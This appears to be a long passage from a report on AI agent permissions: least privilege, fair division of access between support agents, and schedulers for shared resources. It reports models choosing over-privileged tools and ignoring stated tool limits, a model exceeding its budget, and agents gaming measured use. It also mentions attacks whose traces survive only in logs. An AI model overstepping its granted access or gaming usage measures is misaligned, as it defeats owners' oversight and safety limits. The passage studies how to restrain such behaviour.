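*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, the set of 544 tasks that Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues later used to test privilege labels. The standard tools were enough for every task, but six of the eleven models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, and GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

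Much of the problem came from the temporary errors built into the test. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 more after trying a single standard tool and in another 35 after trying two. An owner could reduce this risk by making the standard tools more reliable, without changing the agent's permissions.

General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training that taught them to refuse harmful requests. One model's harm score on a separate benchmark fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model's harm score also fell sharply, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from choosing a tool with only the privileges a harmless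 task needs. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked much better. It reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%, and the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics and tool use stayed within a point of their earlier values.

*FORTIS* tests how convenience affects the skills and tools that models choose. The ten models tested failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of 600 requests to choose a skill, and on 45.2% to 66.6% of 1,543 requests to choose tools within a skill. When a broader tool required fewer details from the agent, the failure rate for choosing tools rose to between 75.0% and 97.8%. The models chose tools outside the skill's limits even though they had been given those limits in plain language. The researchers conclude that software outside the model has to enforce such limits.

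These rates overstate the danger somewhat. *FORTIS* counts any tool beyond the smallest sufficient set as excess privilege, even if the extra tool is harmless, and it counts a missing answer as a failure. GPT-5.4 gave no usable answer to 22.8% of the tool requests. Both benchmarks also simulate their tools, and newer models have appeared since.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues found that labels showing an agent how powerful each tool is mostly delayed its use of powerful tools. The table therefore presents task completion and risk together, with the share of the 544 tasks that three models completed and the share in which they used a powerful tool at any point.

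| | Qwen3.5-397B: completed | Powerful tool used | DeepSeek-v3.2: completed | Powerful tool used | GPT-5.2: completed | Powerful tool used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No guidance | 96.0% | 77.2% | 66.7% | 62.9% | 66.9% | 16.0% |
| Privilege labels | 94.5% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 71.3% | 62.1% | 9.7% |
| Instruction to use the least power | 93.0% | 53.5% | 86.0% | 67.3% | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| Both | 90.4% | 39.3% | 82.0% | 51.3% | 68.2% | 2.4% |

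For DeepSeek and GPT-5.2, using both measures dominates giving no guidance, because the models completed more tasks and used powerful tools less. Labels alone are also dominated. For Qwen, all four options are on the frontier, so each reduction in risk comes with fewer completed tasks. Completing slightly fewer tasks may still be worthwhile, since Qwen finished 51.1% of tasks without ever using a powerful tool when both measures were used, compared with 18.8% without guidance. Owners need to test their own models, because a measure that doesn't lower task completion for one model can lower it sharply for another. With labels, Llama-3.1-8B completed 45.2% of tasks instead of 82.0%, mainly because it called tools that did not exist.

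The benefit seems to have come from the information about privilege rather than the extra text. When the researchers added each tool's typical response time instead, no model made significantly fewer over-privileged choices, and DeepSeek made more. The labels do not need to be perfect, since two smaller Qwen models kept most of the benefit when the researchers replaced 30% of the privilege figures with random numbers.

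None of these conditions forced an agent to stay within a budget. Elastic least privilege would go further by showing the agent how much of its budget each action would use, deducting from that budget for authority it keeps but does not use, and letting it return that authority early. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested whether agents plan differently when they see these amounts. They suggest showing agents the amounts with and without an enforced budget, to learn whether agents respond to the information or only to the constraint.

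### Options between yes and no

As a middle option between unrestricted email and no email, the company could limit East to the current ticket's customer and records, as described earlier, and require approval for the 4 cases an hour that need a message to a courier. East would then resolve 86 × 95% + 4 × 70% = 84.5 cases an hour.

| Option for East | Cases resolved an hour | Main risk that remains |
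|---|---:|---|
| Email without approval | 85.5 | A stranger receives a customer's record |
| Narrower arguments, with approval for exceptions | 84.5 | The customer receives bad advice |
| Approval for every email | 63 | An approver misses a bad message |
| No email | 63 or fewer | None from email |

Narrower arguments cost the company one resolved case an hour, worth €4. Spread over 90 cases, that is about 4.4 cents a case. If the restriction prevents the €10,000 misuse, it pays for itself as long as that misuse would otherwise happen at least once in 225,000 cases. The company would need extraordinary confidence in its defences to reject the restriction, so it can decide without a precise estimate of *p*.

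The remaining risk is also easier to judge. Narrower arguments gain the company €86 an hour, or about €0.96 a case, compared with requiring approval for every email. If bad advice to one customer costs €200, they break even when East gives such advice in about 1 case in 210. About 630 cases without an incident, or seven hours of work, would show that the rate is lower. An attacker could still change the rate later, but each successful attack would do far less damage.

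Refusing a permission is the right choice when the company can't tolerate the harm and no narrower form of the permission would prevent it. Refusal is easy to enforce, but it hurts whoever needed the work done. Refusing email altogether would hurt West's customers most, because West resolves only 40% of its cases without free email.

Human approval works best for actions that are rare, serious and easy to judge. Approvers are short of time, and users of one coding agent accepted nearly every request, so routine approval may provide less protection than it seems to. In Jing's system, an unanswered request counts as a refusal, so an overloaded approver delays the waiting team's work instead of letting a dangerous action through.

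Making an action reversible reduces the loss from misuse but not its probability. The company could hold East's emails for ten minutes before sending them, keep earlier versions of the product documents, or pay refunds as store credit that it can cancel. These measures help only if a person or an automated check detects the mistake in time; otherwise, holding the emails only makes customers wait longer.

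Undoing an action may not undo its effects. Restoring a product document doesn't help a customer who has already installed a boiler from the wrong instructions. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a later legitimate action sometimes overwrote the result of an attack, so the final state looked clean and the attack was visible only in the log of actions. An owner who relies on undoing actions should therefore check the log as well as the final result.

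These alternatives can also remove a conflict between teams. If narrower arguments reduce the risk enough, the company can give East and West the same restricted permission, and neither agent's customers have to lose out.

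## Choosing a standard of fairness

Narrower permissions often let two agents have the same access safely. When they don't, one team has to go without, and the company owes that team a reason. The company will rarely find one in security research. *AC4A* (2026) describes software that enforces an agent's permissions, but deliberately leaves open what those permissions should be. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys four areas of research on agent permissions, none of them fair division. The standards discussed here come from moral philosophy and the mathematics of fair division. Researchers developed them for other goods, so applying them to agents is mostly reasoning by analogy.

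### Whose claims count

The claim to an agent's permissions ordinarily belongs to the people or organisation it acts for. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that when a user is entitled to use a website, an authorised agent exercises the user's entitlement and needs none of its own. They compare the agent to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient, and to a web browser the user has chosen. Their argument concerns consumers and online platforms, and a support team has no such prior right to its employer's mailbox. But if West lost its email permission, its team and its customers would still be the ones with grounds to complain.

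Counting agents as claimants would also create a practical problem, because if each agent were due an equal share, a team could increase its access by starting ten copies of its agent. Claimants with equal claims may also differ in how much they use. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that agents answering a single query may generate 20 times as much web traffic as a person.

The company still has to choose among several possible claimants. Its two support teams might have equal claims as teams, but East serves 90 customers an hour and West serves 30, so counting customers gives East's queue three times the weight. If different vendors built East and West, the vendors might claim an equal chance to compete. That claim is strongest when the owner's own agent also competes, as in the dispute over rival assistants. A customer whose record might leak has a different claim, to be protected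 from harm, and the company should meet it through its safety limits before dividing the remaining access.

Some philosophers think that AI systems could develop interests of their own, for example if they became conscious. Such a system might have a claim not to be mistreated, but that claim alone would not entitle it to more tools than its work requires. In what follows, the claimants are the teams and their customers.

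### One email permission for two support agents

Suppose the company cannot safely narrow the email permission and will accept the risk of unapproved email from only one support agent at a time. It has four simple options.

| Who may send email without approval | East's success rate | West's success rate | Gap in points | Cases resolved an hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| East | 95% | 40% | 55 | 97.5 |
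| West | 70% | 90% | 20 | 90 |
| Neither | 70% | 40% | 30 | 75 |
| Each in alternate hours | 82.5% | 65% | 17.5 | 93.75 |

The company could also divide the time unequally. If East has the permission for a share *t* of each hour, its success rate is (70 + 25*t*)% and West's is (90 − 50*t*)%. The rates are equal when *t* = 4/15, which gives East 16 minutes and West 44 minutes. Both agents then have a success rate of 76.7%, and together they resolve 92 cases an hour.

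| Standard | What it requires | Which of the four options it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Identical sets | Every agent holds the same permissions | Neither, or alternate hours if judged over the day |
| Equal treatment | Agents with the same task and record get the same access | Alternate hours, if East and West count as alike |
| Enough for each task | Every agent reaches a chosen success rate | West at 70%; West or alternate hours at 65% |
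| Equal chance of success | Success rates are as close as possible | Alternate hours |
| Greatest total | The agents together resolve as many cases as possible | East |
| Max-min | The lowest success rate is as high as possible | West |
| Envy-freeness | No claimant would do better with another's share | Neither, or alternate hours |
| Weighted shares | Access depends on priority or trust | Depends on the weights |

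Once unequal time shares are allowed, equal chance and max-min both favour the 16-minute split.

### Comparing permissions

Identical permission sets are easy to check and leave little room for favouritism, but they don't suit agents with different jobs. The company's four agents have no needed permission in common, so any identical set except an empty one over-grants to at least one agent. Avoiding under-grants would mean giving every agent all seven permissions, which more than doubles the total risk weight. Restricting the rule to agents that do the same work brings it close to equal treatment.

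Equal treatment requires the company to decide which differences between agents matter. East and West do the same job, but East has three times as many cases, and email raises West's success rate by twice as many points as it raises East's. If every such difference counts, no two agents are alike, and the rule permits any allocation as long as the company applies its reasons consistently. If it cites caseload when that favours East, it must also do so when that counts against East.

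An agent's record depends partly on what it was allowed to do. If only East had email, East would succeed 95% of the time and West 40%. West would look far worse at its job, even though the gap would be only 5 points if both had email. A fair comparison uses records that both agents earned with the same permissions.

### Comparing results

The "enough for each task" standard adds to least privilege a duty to grant at least what a task requires. It is hard to decide how much success is enough. None of the four options brings both agents to 75%, although the 16-minute split does. No division of the hour brings both above 76.7%, so if the level is set higher, at least one agent must fall short, and the standard doesn't determine which. It also permits any inequality once both agents reach the chosen level. The company can make the level less arbitrary by tying it to something outside the dispute,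 such as a response it has promised its customers, but it will need another standard when it can't keep that promise.

An equal chance of success is attractive because customers don't choose which agent receives their ticket. But the company could achieve it by slowing East until both agents resolved 40% of their cases, which would make nobody better off. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. Many egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several, so the company can prefer a smaller gap between the agents while rejecting any option that hurts some people and helps no one. If West receives harder tickets, the company should also allow for that, because part of the gap would remain whatever permissions it granted.

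Maximising the total number of cases resolved would leave the email permission with East all day. West's customers would remain at 40%, even though email makes a bigger difference to each of them. This looks unfair to West's team, but it's easier to defend if the claimants are individual customers. Email lets East resolve 22.5 more cases an hour and West only 15 more, so choosing West leaves 7.5 more customers an hour without a resolution. Those customers could reasonably ask why they should count for less because they are in the longer queue. A simple total also treats every case as equally important. If West's customers had broken boilers in winter and the company counted each of their cases as more than 1.5 of East's, the weighted total would favour West.

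Max-min raises the lowest success rate from 40% to 70%. Critics object that it ignores everyone except the worst-off, so a small gain for them can outweigh any loss to others. Giving West the permission all day instead of in alternate hours raises the lowest rate by 5 percentage points but reduces the number of resolved cases by 3.75 an hour. Max-min would require the same choice even if the reduction were thousands of cases. Supporters reply that it is unreasonable to ask the people with least to accept even less so that better-off people can gain. Prioritarianism, a more moderate position, gives extra weight to gains for the worse-off but lets a large enough gain for others outweigh them.

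### Envy and weighted shares

An allocation is envy-free if no claimant would do better with another's share. If the teams alternate hours, neither would gain by swapping its total time with the other's. Giving East 16 minutes and West 44 is not envy-free, because East would resolve more cases with West's 44 minutes. No division of the hour is both envy-free and equal in its results, because even a full hour of email for each agent would leave East ahead by 95% to 90%. The company therefore has to decide whether the teams are owed equal access or equal results.

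Giving everyone nothing satisfies envy-freeness, an awkward feature it shares with identical sets. Researchers usually deal with this by requiring efficiency too. That rules out "Neither", since granting email to West would help West's customers without making East's worse off.

Nash welfare, a well-known compromise between raising the total and helping the worst-off, multiplies the claimants' values together instead of adding them. *Fair Allocation of Conflicting Items* (Hummel and Hetland, 2022) includes it among four criteria. If the company counts only the percentage points that email adds, the product is 25*t* × 50(1 − *t*), which is highest when each agent has the permission half the time. If it multiplies the full success rates, the product is highest when West always has the permission. The company therefore still has to decide how to value a share before it can use Nash welfare.

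Weighted shares give more to teams with stronger claims. If the company divided time in proportion to caseload, East would have 45 minutes and West 15. Their success rates would be 88.75% and 52.5%, and together they would resolve about 95.6 cases an hour. But a company can justify any result by choosing suitable weights. It can guard against this by setting the weights before it knows which team they favour and applying them to every team.

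Weights based on trust could also trap an agent that starts with too little access. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. Such caution makes sense, but an agent that failed because it lacked a tool would lose trust and then lose more tools. The company could avoid this by counting misuse of a permission against an agent but not tasks it lacked the access to finish. It could also give an agent with a short record a limited trial.

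### Permissions that may not be held together

With several permissions to divide, one claimant will often prefer another's share whatever the owner does. Researchers therefore use a weaker standard called envy-free up to one item, or EF1. A claimant may envy another's share, as long as removing some single item from that share would end the envy. If *A<sub>i</sub>* and *A<sub>j</sub>* are the shares of claimants *i* and *j*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the value that *i* places on a share, EF1 requires

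*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) ≥ *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>* without *g*) for some item *g* in *A<sub>j</sub>*,

for every pair of claimants in which *j* has at least one item.

EF1 provides little protection when one permission matters far more than the others. If only East has email, removing email from East's share would end West's envy. The allocation is therefore EF1, even though West resolves only 40% of its cases. The standard is more useful for dividing many permissions of similar value.

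Safety rules make the division harder because they can forbid one agent from holding certain permissions together. Hummel and Hetland model this as a graph in which each point is an item and each line joins two items that nobody may hold together. In one of their examples, which closely resembles separation of duty, a university should not appoint one person to two posts if the holder of one approves proposals from the other. An EF1 allocation always exists for ordinary goods without such conflicts, but might not exist when there are conflicts.

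*Fair Allocation under Conflict Constraints* (Equbal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that EF1 can also clash with efficiency. The paper counts an allocation as efficient if it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no permitted change would help one claimant without hurting another. In its example, two claimants divide six items arranged in a ring, and neither may hold two neighbouring items. Both value the items, in order, at 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2.

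The only efficient allocations give one claimant the three items worth 2 and the other the three items worth 1, so the shares are worth 6 and 3. Removing one item from the larger share still leaves 4, which is more than 3, so EF1 fails. The owner could instead give the first claimant the second and fourth items and the second claimant the third and sixth. These shares are worth 4 and 3, which satisfies EF1. But two items go unused, and the first claimant could have had 6 without reducing the second claimant's 3.

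That allocation does pass a weaker test of efficiency called maximality, because neither claimant could add an unused item without creating a conflict. For two claimants, Equbal and colleagues prove that an allocation can always be both EF1 and maximal, as long as adding items never makes a share worth less. They first assume both claimants have the same values. The first claimant starts with the most valuable set of items that don't conflict, and the set then passes to the second claimant one item at a time. At some point the envy changes direction, and each step is small enough that at least one of the allocations just before and after that point must be EF1. If the claimants have different values, the owner divides the items using one claimant's values and lets the other choose a share.

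With three or more agents, there may be no allocation that is both EF1 and maximal. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A company with four agents could check the possible allocations.

These impossibility results describe the worst case. Hummel and Hetland also generated 18,629 random conflict graphs and found an EF1 allocation in every instance. However, permissions may be harder to allocate fairly than the items in these random graphs. They prove that EF1 can be impossible when one item conflicts with at least as many others as there are claimants. External email could easily be such an item, because it is dangerous when combined with many kinds of private data.

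In some settings, a forbidden pair is undesirable but tolerable. *Fair Division with Soft Conflicts* (Yoneda and Yoneda, 2026) gives the example of dividing pupils into classes, where every child needs a place even if two who get on badly end up together. When all the claimants value the items alike, the paper's method finds an EF1 allocation with at most |*E*|/*n* violations, where |*E*| is the number of conflicting pairs and *n* is the number of claimants. With 12 conflicting pairs and 3 claimants, that allows up to 4 violations. This might be acceptable for pairs that only need extra monitoring, but not for a pair that lets an agent approve its own payments, because a single violation defeats the rule.

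The graph can't represent two features of agent security. Each line joins two permissions, but the lethal trifecta is a conflict among three, any two of which may be acceptable together. The graph also restricts only what each agent holds, so it would miss the route from Research to East's customer records. The company therefore has to check the whole group again after dividing the permissions fairly.

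### Permissions that can be copied

Fair-division theory usually assumes that when one claimant gets an item, the others can't have it. But most permissions can be copied, so an owner can often end one claimant's envy without taking anything from another. The argument that follows is an inference from the definitions, not a published finding about agents.

If every agent holds all the permissions it needs, none would do its work better with another agent's set. Least privilege with no under-grants is therefore envy-free, even though the sets may look very unequal. The research agent, for example, has no email access because it doesn't need it. The argument also suggests that an owner should have to justify refusing an agent a permission that it needs and another agent has, by pointing to a limit on capacity, a safety risk or a conflict of interest.

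Copying a permission doesn't help when capacity is limited, as with record queries, or when it would be unsafe, as in the email case. When principals compete, giving a rival the same permission ends the rival's envy but also takes away the first holder's advantage, though that may well be fair.

Mathematicians have studied cases where an item has several copies but not enough for everyone. *On the Existence of Fair Allocations for Goods and Chores* (2025) cites a result that, under certain conditions, enough copies of each item make an envy-free allocation possible. A limited number of copies may not be enough even for a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to any item, which requires that the envy end whichever single item is removed. *Unified Fair Allocation of Goods and Chores via Copies* (2021) considers this standard.

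Its counterexample has three claimants and four items worth 1, 2, 3 and 9. Each item has two copies, and no claimant may hold both. One claimant must go without the item worth 9 and so gets at most 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. At least three copies of the less valuable items remain for the other two claimants, so one of them holds the item worth 9 and something else. Removing a less valuable item from that share still leaves at least 9, so the first claimant still envies it. A safety rule that allowed only two of three agents to hold each permission could produce the same problem.

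Copies can also make simple turn-taking methods fail. In an example from *Fair Division via Resource Augmentation* (2025), the only copy left for the last participant is of an item it already has.

### Inequality between users with different agents

The discussion so far has assumed that one company divides access among agents it controls. Users also encounter one another's agents in markets and public services, where nobody allocates all the access. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, revised August 2026) uses its title phrase for differences in power and outcomes that result from unequal access to agents. It distinguishes between the availability, quality and quantity of agents.

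Availability covers whether an agent is offered to someone and whether that person can afford and use it. Quality covers a model's intelligence, speed, reliability, tendencies (such as how aggressively it bargains), and tool use. Permissions belong mainly under tool use. Sharp and colleagues expect tool use and intelligence to be the two aspects of quality that matter most for inequality. These two can change independently. For example, cheaper models might narrow the gap in intelligence while the firms that control databases and software connections keep the gap in tool use wide.

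Quantity is the number of agents that a person or organisation can run. Several limited agents may outperform a single, more capable one, although adding near-identical agents brings diminishing returns.

Sharp and colleagues do not say what distribution would be fair, and they describe many of the relevant technologies as largely unmeasured. They see promise in making agents available to everyone as a minimum and in designing the surrounding infrastructure in the public interest. They also discuss "universal basic agency", a version of the "enough" standard applied to a whole society, in which everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones.

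The experiments in this area mostly compare models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products as buyers and sellers. When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, it received 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did as the seller. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more.

The researchers also gave buyers five different budgets, the closest thing in the study to a difference in permissions. Buyers with lower budgets obtained larger discounts. But a buyer that can't afford the full price can only buy within its budget at a discount, so this result doesn't show that tighter limits make agents bargain better. The budgets were also only instructions, and Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weaker models, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases. Software that enforced a spending limit would have prevented this.

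Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of different models in a market with real goods. Agents acted for 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend. In two of the market's four versions, each participant had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12.

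The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the set of deals Haiku made. The participants were volunteers from one company, but the result is a reason not to judge fairness by the number of complaints.

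The effect of model strength is also inconsistent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that larger Qwen models got better deals. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a similar trend among Gemini models but no consistent link between size and results across all the models tested. Buyers did worse against a monopoly seller whichever model they used. Żywot, Chen and colleagues found in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) that well-coordinated small models could match or beat a larger model working alone. They varied the models' size, coordination and reasoning but did not study unequal permissions.

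Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a test of data access in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. They told some negotiating agents what the other side wanted, which an agent might also learn if it had permission to read a customer profile. The agents understood the information but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome. Having more data may therefore be less of an advantage than it appears, at least for the models tested.

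These experiments are good evidence that a stronger model can get its user a better deal. But none of them gave competing users the same model and varied only the tools or data their agents could use, so the claim that unequal permissions can also give one user an advantage is still an inference.

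## Sharing out access that is limited

Once the company has chosen a standard of fairness, it needs a procedure for turning it into numbers. This matters most for limited access: calls to a rate-limited service, computing time, spending budgets, human approvals, and actions that only one agent can take at a time. The company can divide calls or money into amounts, but agents can share an exclusive action only by taking turns. Most of the procedures come from research on shared computers and networks, and they differ in how easily a claimant can cheat.

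### Dividing the record queries

East wants 900 record queries an hour, and West and Refunds want 300 each, but only 1,000 are available.

With proportional cuts, the company divides the capacity by the total requested and multiplies each request by the result. Here the result is 1,000/1,500, or two thirds, so East gets 600 queries and the others get 200 each. Every team can handle the same fraction of its cases, which is easy to explain. However, a team can always increase its share by requesting more. If East claimed to need 1,800 queries, it would get 750 and leave the others with 125 each.

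Max-min filling starts from equal shares:

1. Divide the capacity equally among the claimants.
2. If any claimant wants less than its share, give it what it wants and set it aside.
3. Divide what is left equally among the remaining claimants, and repeat until none of them wants less than its share.

An equal share is 333 queries. West and Refunds want only 300 each, so they get their full requests and East gets the remaining 400. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a conference talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two reasons why schedulers so often use this method. Each of *n* claimants can count on 1/*n* of the resource if it wants that much, and no claimant gains by asking for more than it needs. East, for example, would still get 400 if it claimed 1,800.

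Under max-min filling, a team can get more queries by running more copies of its agent, unless the company divides the queries among teams instead of agents. With ten copies of East, each asking for 90 queries, all twelve agents would get about 83, and East's team would get 833 in total. The company can also give each team a weight, for example in proportion to its caseload.

| Method | East | West | Refunds |
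|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional cuts | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Proportional cuts, if East claims 1,800 | 750 | 125 | 125 |
| Max-min filling | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Max-min filling, if East counts as ten agents | 833 | 83 | 83 |
| Max-min filling, weighted by caseload | 525 | 175 | 300 |

Without weights, max-min filling lets West and Refunds handle all their cases, while East handles only 40 of its 90. This is fair if the teams are the claimants, but it might seem unfair to East's customers.

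### Dividing queries and approvals together

The agents also could not use all of their 400, 300 and 300 queries. Those queries are enough for 40 of East's cases, 30 of West's and 60 refunds, which together need 74 human approvals, but the company has only 60.

Filling each resource separately wastes some of both. It would give East 18 approvals, West 6 and Refunds 36. Refunds could then pay only 36 customers and would leave 120 of its queries unused. East would have enough approvals for 90 cases but enough queries for only 40.

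*Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011) introduced a method for dividing several resources at once. A claimant's dominant resource is the one it uses the largest fraction of, and its dominant share is that fraction. Dominant resource fairness (DRF) applies max-min filling to dominant shares.

Suppose that West is idle for an hour. Each of East's cases uses 10 of the 1,000 queries (1%) and an average of 0.2 of the 60 approvals (0.33%), so East's dominant resource is queries. Each refund uses 5 queries (0.5%) and one approval (1.67%), so the dominant resource for Refunds is approvals. If both agents have a dominant share of *x*, East handles 100*x* cases and Refunds handles 60*x*. The limits are

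queries: 1,000*x* + 300*x* ≤ 1,000

approvals: 20*x* + 60*x* ≤ 60.

The query limit would allow *x* to reach 0.769, but the approval limit caps it at 0.75. East therefore handles 75 cases and Refunds pays 45 refunds. Together they use 975 queries and all 60 approvals.

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a general formula for cases like this one, in which no claimant runs out of work. Let *d<sub>ir</sub>* be the fraction of resource *r* that claimant *i* uses, divided by the fraction it uses of its dominant resource. Then

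*x* = 1 / max<sub>*r*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *d<sub>ir</sub>*.

For queries the sum is 1 + 0.3, and for approvals it is 1/3 + 1. The larger sum is 4/3, which again gives 0.75.

The company can do this without solving any equations by starting the next task from the team with the smallest dominant share whenever a query slot and an approver are free.

### What dominant resource fairness guarantees

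DRF has four main guarantees, which the example satisfies as follows.

| Guarantee | In the example |
|---|---|
| Nobody does worse than with an equal split | Half of everything would allow 50 cases and 30 refunds |
| Nobody would do better with another's share | East could handle 22 cases with Refunds' share; Refunds could pay 15 refunds with East's |
| Nobody can gain without somebody else losing | All 60 approvals are in use |
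| Nobody gains by misstating its needs | Refunds would lose by exaggerating |

Exaggerating its needs doesn't help a team. If Refunds claims to need 10 queries per refund instead of 5, the common share *x* falls to 0.625, and Refunds can pay only 37 customers instead of 45. The false claim also hurts East, which drops from 75 cases to 62 even though it reported its needs honestly.

The guarantees assume that each claimant uses its resources in a fixed ratio. East doesn't quite do this, because four in five of its cases need no approval. It could use the 25 leftover queries for two of those cases without taking anything from Refunds.

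DRF doesn't stop a team from gaining by splitting an agent in two if the company counts each agent as a separate claimant. If East ran as two agents, its team would handle 87 cases and Refunds would issue only 26 refunds. Adding capacity can also leave a claimant worse off. If the company doubled the query limit to 2,000, East could handle all 90 of its cases, but this would take 18 approvals instead of 15, and Refunds would issue 42 refunds instead of 45. Ghodsi and colleagues say that no method can rule this out while keeping both the equal-split guarantee and efficiency.

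When West returns, DRF gives it everything it needs because its request is small. The other two agents then share what remains.

| Method | East's cases | West's cases | Refunds' cases | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional cuts | 60 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| Max-min filling for each resource separately | 40 | 30 | 36 | 106 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 54 | 30 | 32 | 116 |

The highest possible total is 122, so the company loses little by using DRF here. But Parkes and colleagues show that with *m* resources, DRF may produce only about 1/*m* of the best possible total. They also prove the same of any method that guarantees at least an equal split, envy-freeness or no gain from lying.

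Another difficulty is that tasks usually can't be divided, since half a refund is no use to a customer. Parkes and colleagues prove that in this case no method can be efficient, guarantee everyone at least an equal split, and prevent claimants from gaining by lying. They propose assigning one task at a time so that the largest share anyone holds stays as small as possible. This method is efficient and keeps the equal-split guarantee, but a claimant may gain by lying.

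The company can measure what each agent uses instead of relying on claims, but measured use can also be gamed if it determines future access. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to teams that kept them busy enough, so some teams ran programs just to keep the machines busy. An agent could similarly inflate its use with pointless record queries.

### Sharing a model's computing time

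Agents that use the same language model compete for time and memory on the same processors. The most direct evidence on agents comes from studies of this competition, although it concerns delays rather than permissions.

Serving requests in order of arrival works badly for light users. *SAGA* (2026) describes a test with ten customers of varying activity, in which a task counted as on time if it took no more than 1.5 times as long as expected. With vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, 67.3% of all tasks were on time, but only 43.2% of light users' tasks were. With *SAGA*'s scheduler, which treats an agent's whole workflow as one unit, the figures were 99.2% and 98.7%.

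Giving each agent an equal number of tokens isn't enough to make their delays equal. An agent makes many model calls, each of which may have to wait, and a token costs more to process when the agent has a long history to keep in memory. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, therefore measure an agent's slowdown:

*S* = (running time on the shared system + waiting time) / running time alone.

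An agent's normalised slowdown is its actual slowdown divided by the slowdown that equal sharing would have caused. If an agent needs 2 minutes alone and takes 6 minutes when three agents share one processor, its slowdown is 3. Equal sharing would also have made it three times slower, so its normalised slowdown is 1. A figure above 1 means the agent received less than its fair share.

Agents can also block others while they wait for a tool call to finish. The server can keep a waiting agent's history in memory to avoid processing it again. In one of the team's tests, this lowered the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7. Most agents ran faster, but a few waited a very long time for memory that idle agents were holding.

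The team's scheduler, Duru, serves the agent that is furthest behind its fair share. If memory is still full when a waiting agent's normalised slowdown reaches 1, Duru pauses other agents to make room for it. Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru reduced the 99th-percentile slowdown by an average of 44.4%. It completed 91.8% to 127.4% as much work as the scheduler it was compared with. The slowdown got worse in one combination, where long inputs from some agents held up the rest.

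Duru gives each main agent one share and divides it among any sub-agents, so a team gains nothing by having its agent start more of them. But a team that starts ten main agents would get ten shares, so the company would have to group agents by team before using such a scheduler. If the company buys model access from an outside provider, it can't control the provider's processors, but it can measure each team's slowdown and limit how many calls its own agents make at once.

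### Turns and time-limited locks

When only one agent can act at a time, the company has to choose which agent goes next. First come, first served is simple, but it favours agents that ask fastest or most often. A random draw removes the advantage of speed, although a team with more agents still has more chances unless each team gets one entry.

Running jobs one at a time can finish some of them sooner than constant switching, without delaying the others. Suppose the company adds a second agent that edits product documents. It needs 30 minutes for an edit, Research needs 60, and both request access at once. If they switch every minute, the shorter job finishes after about 60 minutes and the longer one after 90. If the shorter job goes first without interruption, it finishes after 30 minutes and the longer one still finishes after 90.

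Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justitia*, apply this idea to agents that share a language model. Their scheduler works out the order in which jobs would finish under equal sharing, then serves them one after another in that order. Each job gets a number when it arrives:

*F* = *V* + *C*,

where *C* is the estimated size of the job and *V* is the amount of service that each active job would have received so far under equal sharing. The job with the lowest *F* goes next. Short jobs therefore tend to go first, but they can't delay a long job forever, because *V* keeps rising and later arrivals get higher numbers.

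In a test with two agents that merged documents, this method reduced the average completion time from 210 to 166 seconds. In a mixed workload of 300 agents, the average was 57.5% lower than with a scheduler that balances the service each agent has received. About 92% of the agents finished no later than they would have with that scheduler, and the worst delay was 26%. The method needs only a rough estimate of each job's size. Errors of up to a factor of three in either direction raised the average completion time by 9.5%.

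A lock makes sure that only the agent whose turn it is can act. If the lock has no time limit, an agent that crashes while holding it will block everyone else. Systems that run on several computers commonly use locks that expire:

1. An agent asks for the lock and joins the queue.
2. When its turn comes, it receives the lock with an expiry time and a number higher than any earlier holder's.
3. It sends that number with every change, and the document system refuses changes that carry an older number.
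4. The lock passes to the next agent when the holder releases it or the time runs out.

The number matters because an agent may stall, lose its lock, and then continue as if it still held the lock. Without the check, the agent could overwrite the next agent's work.

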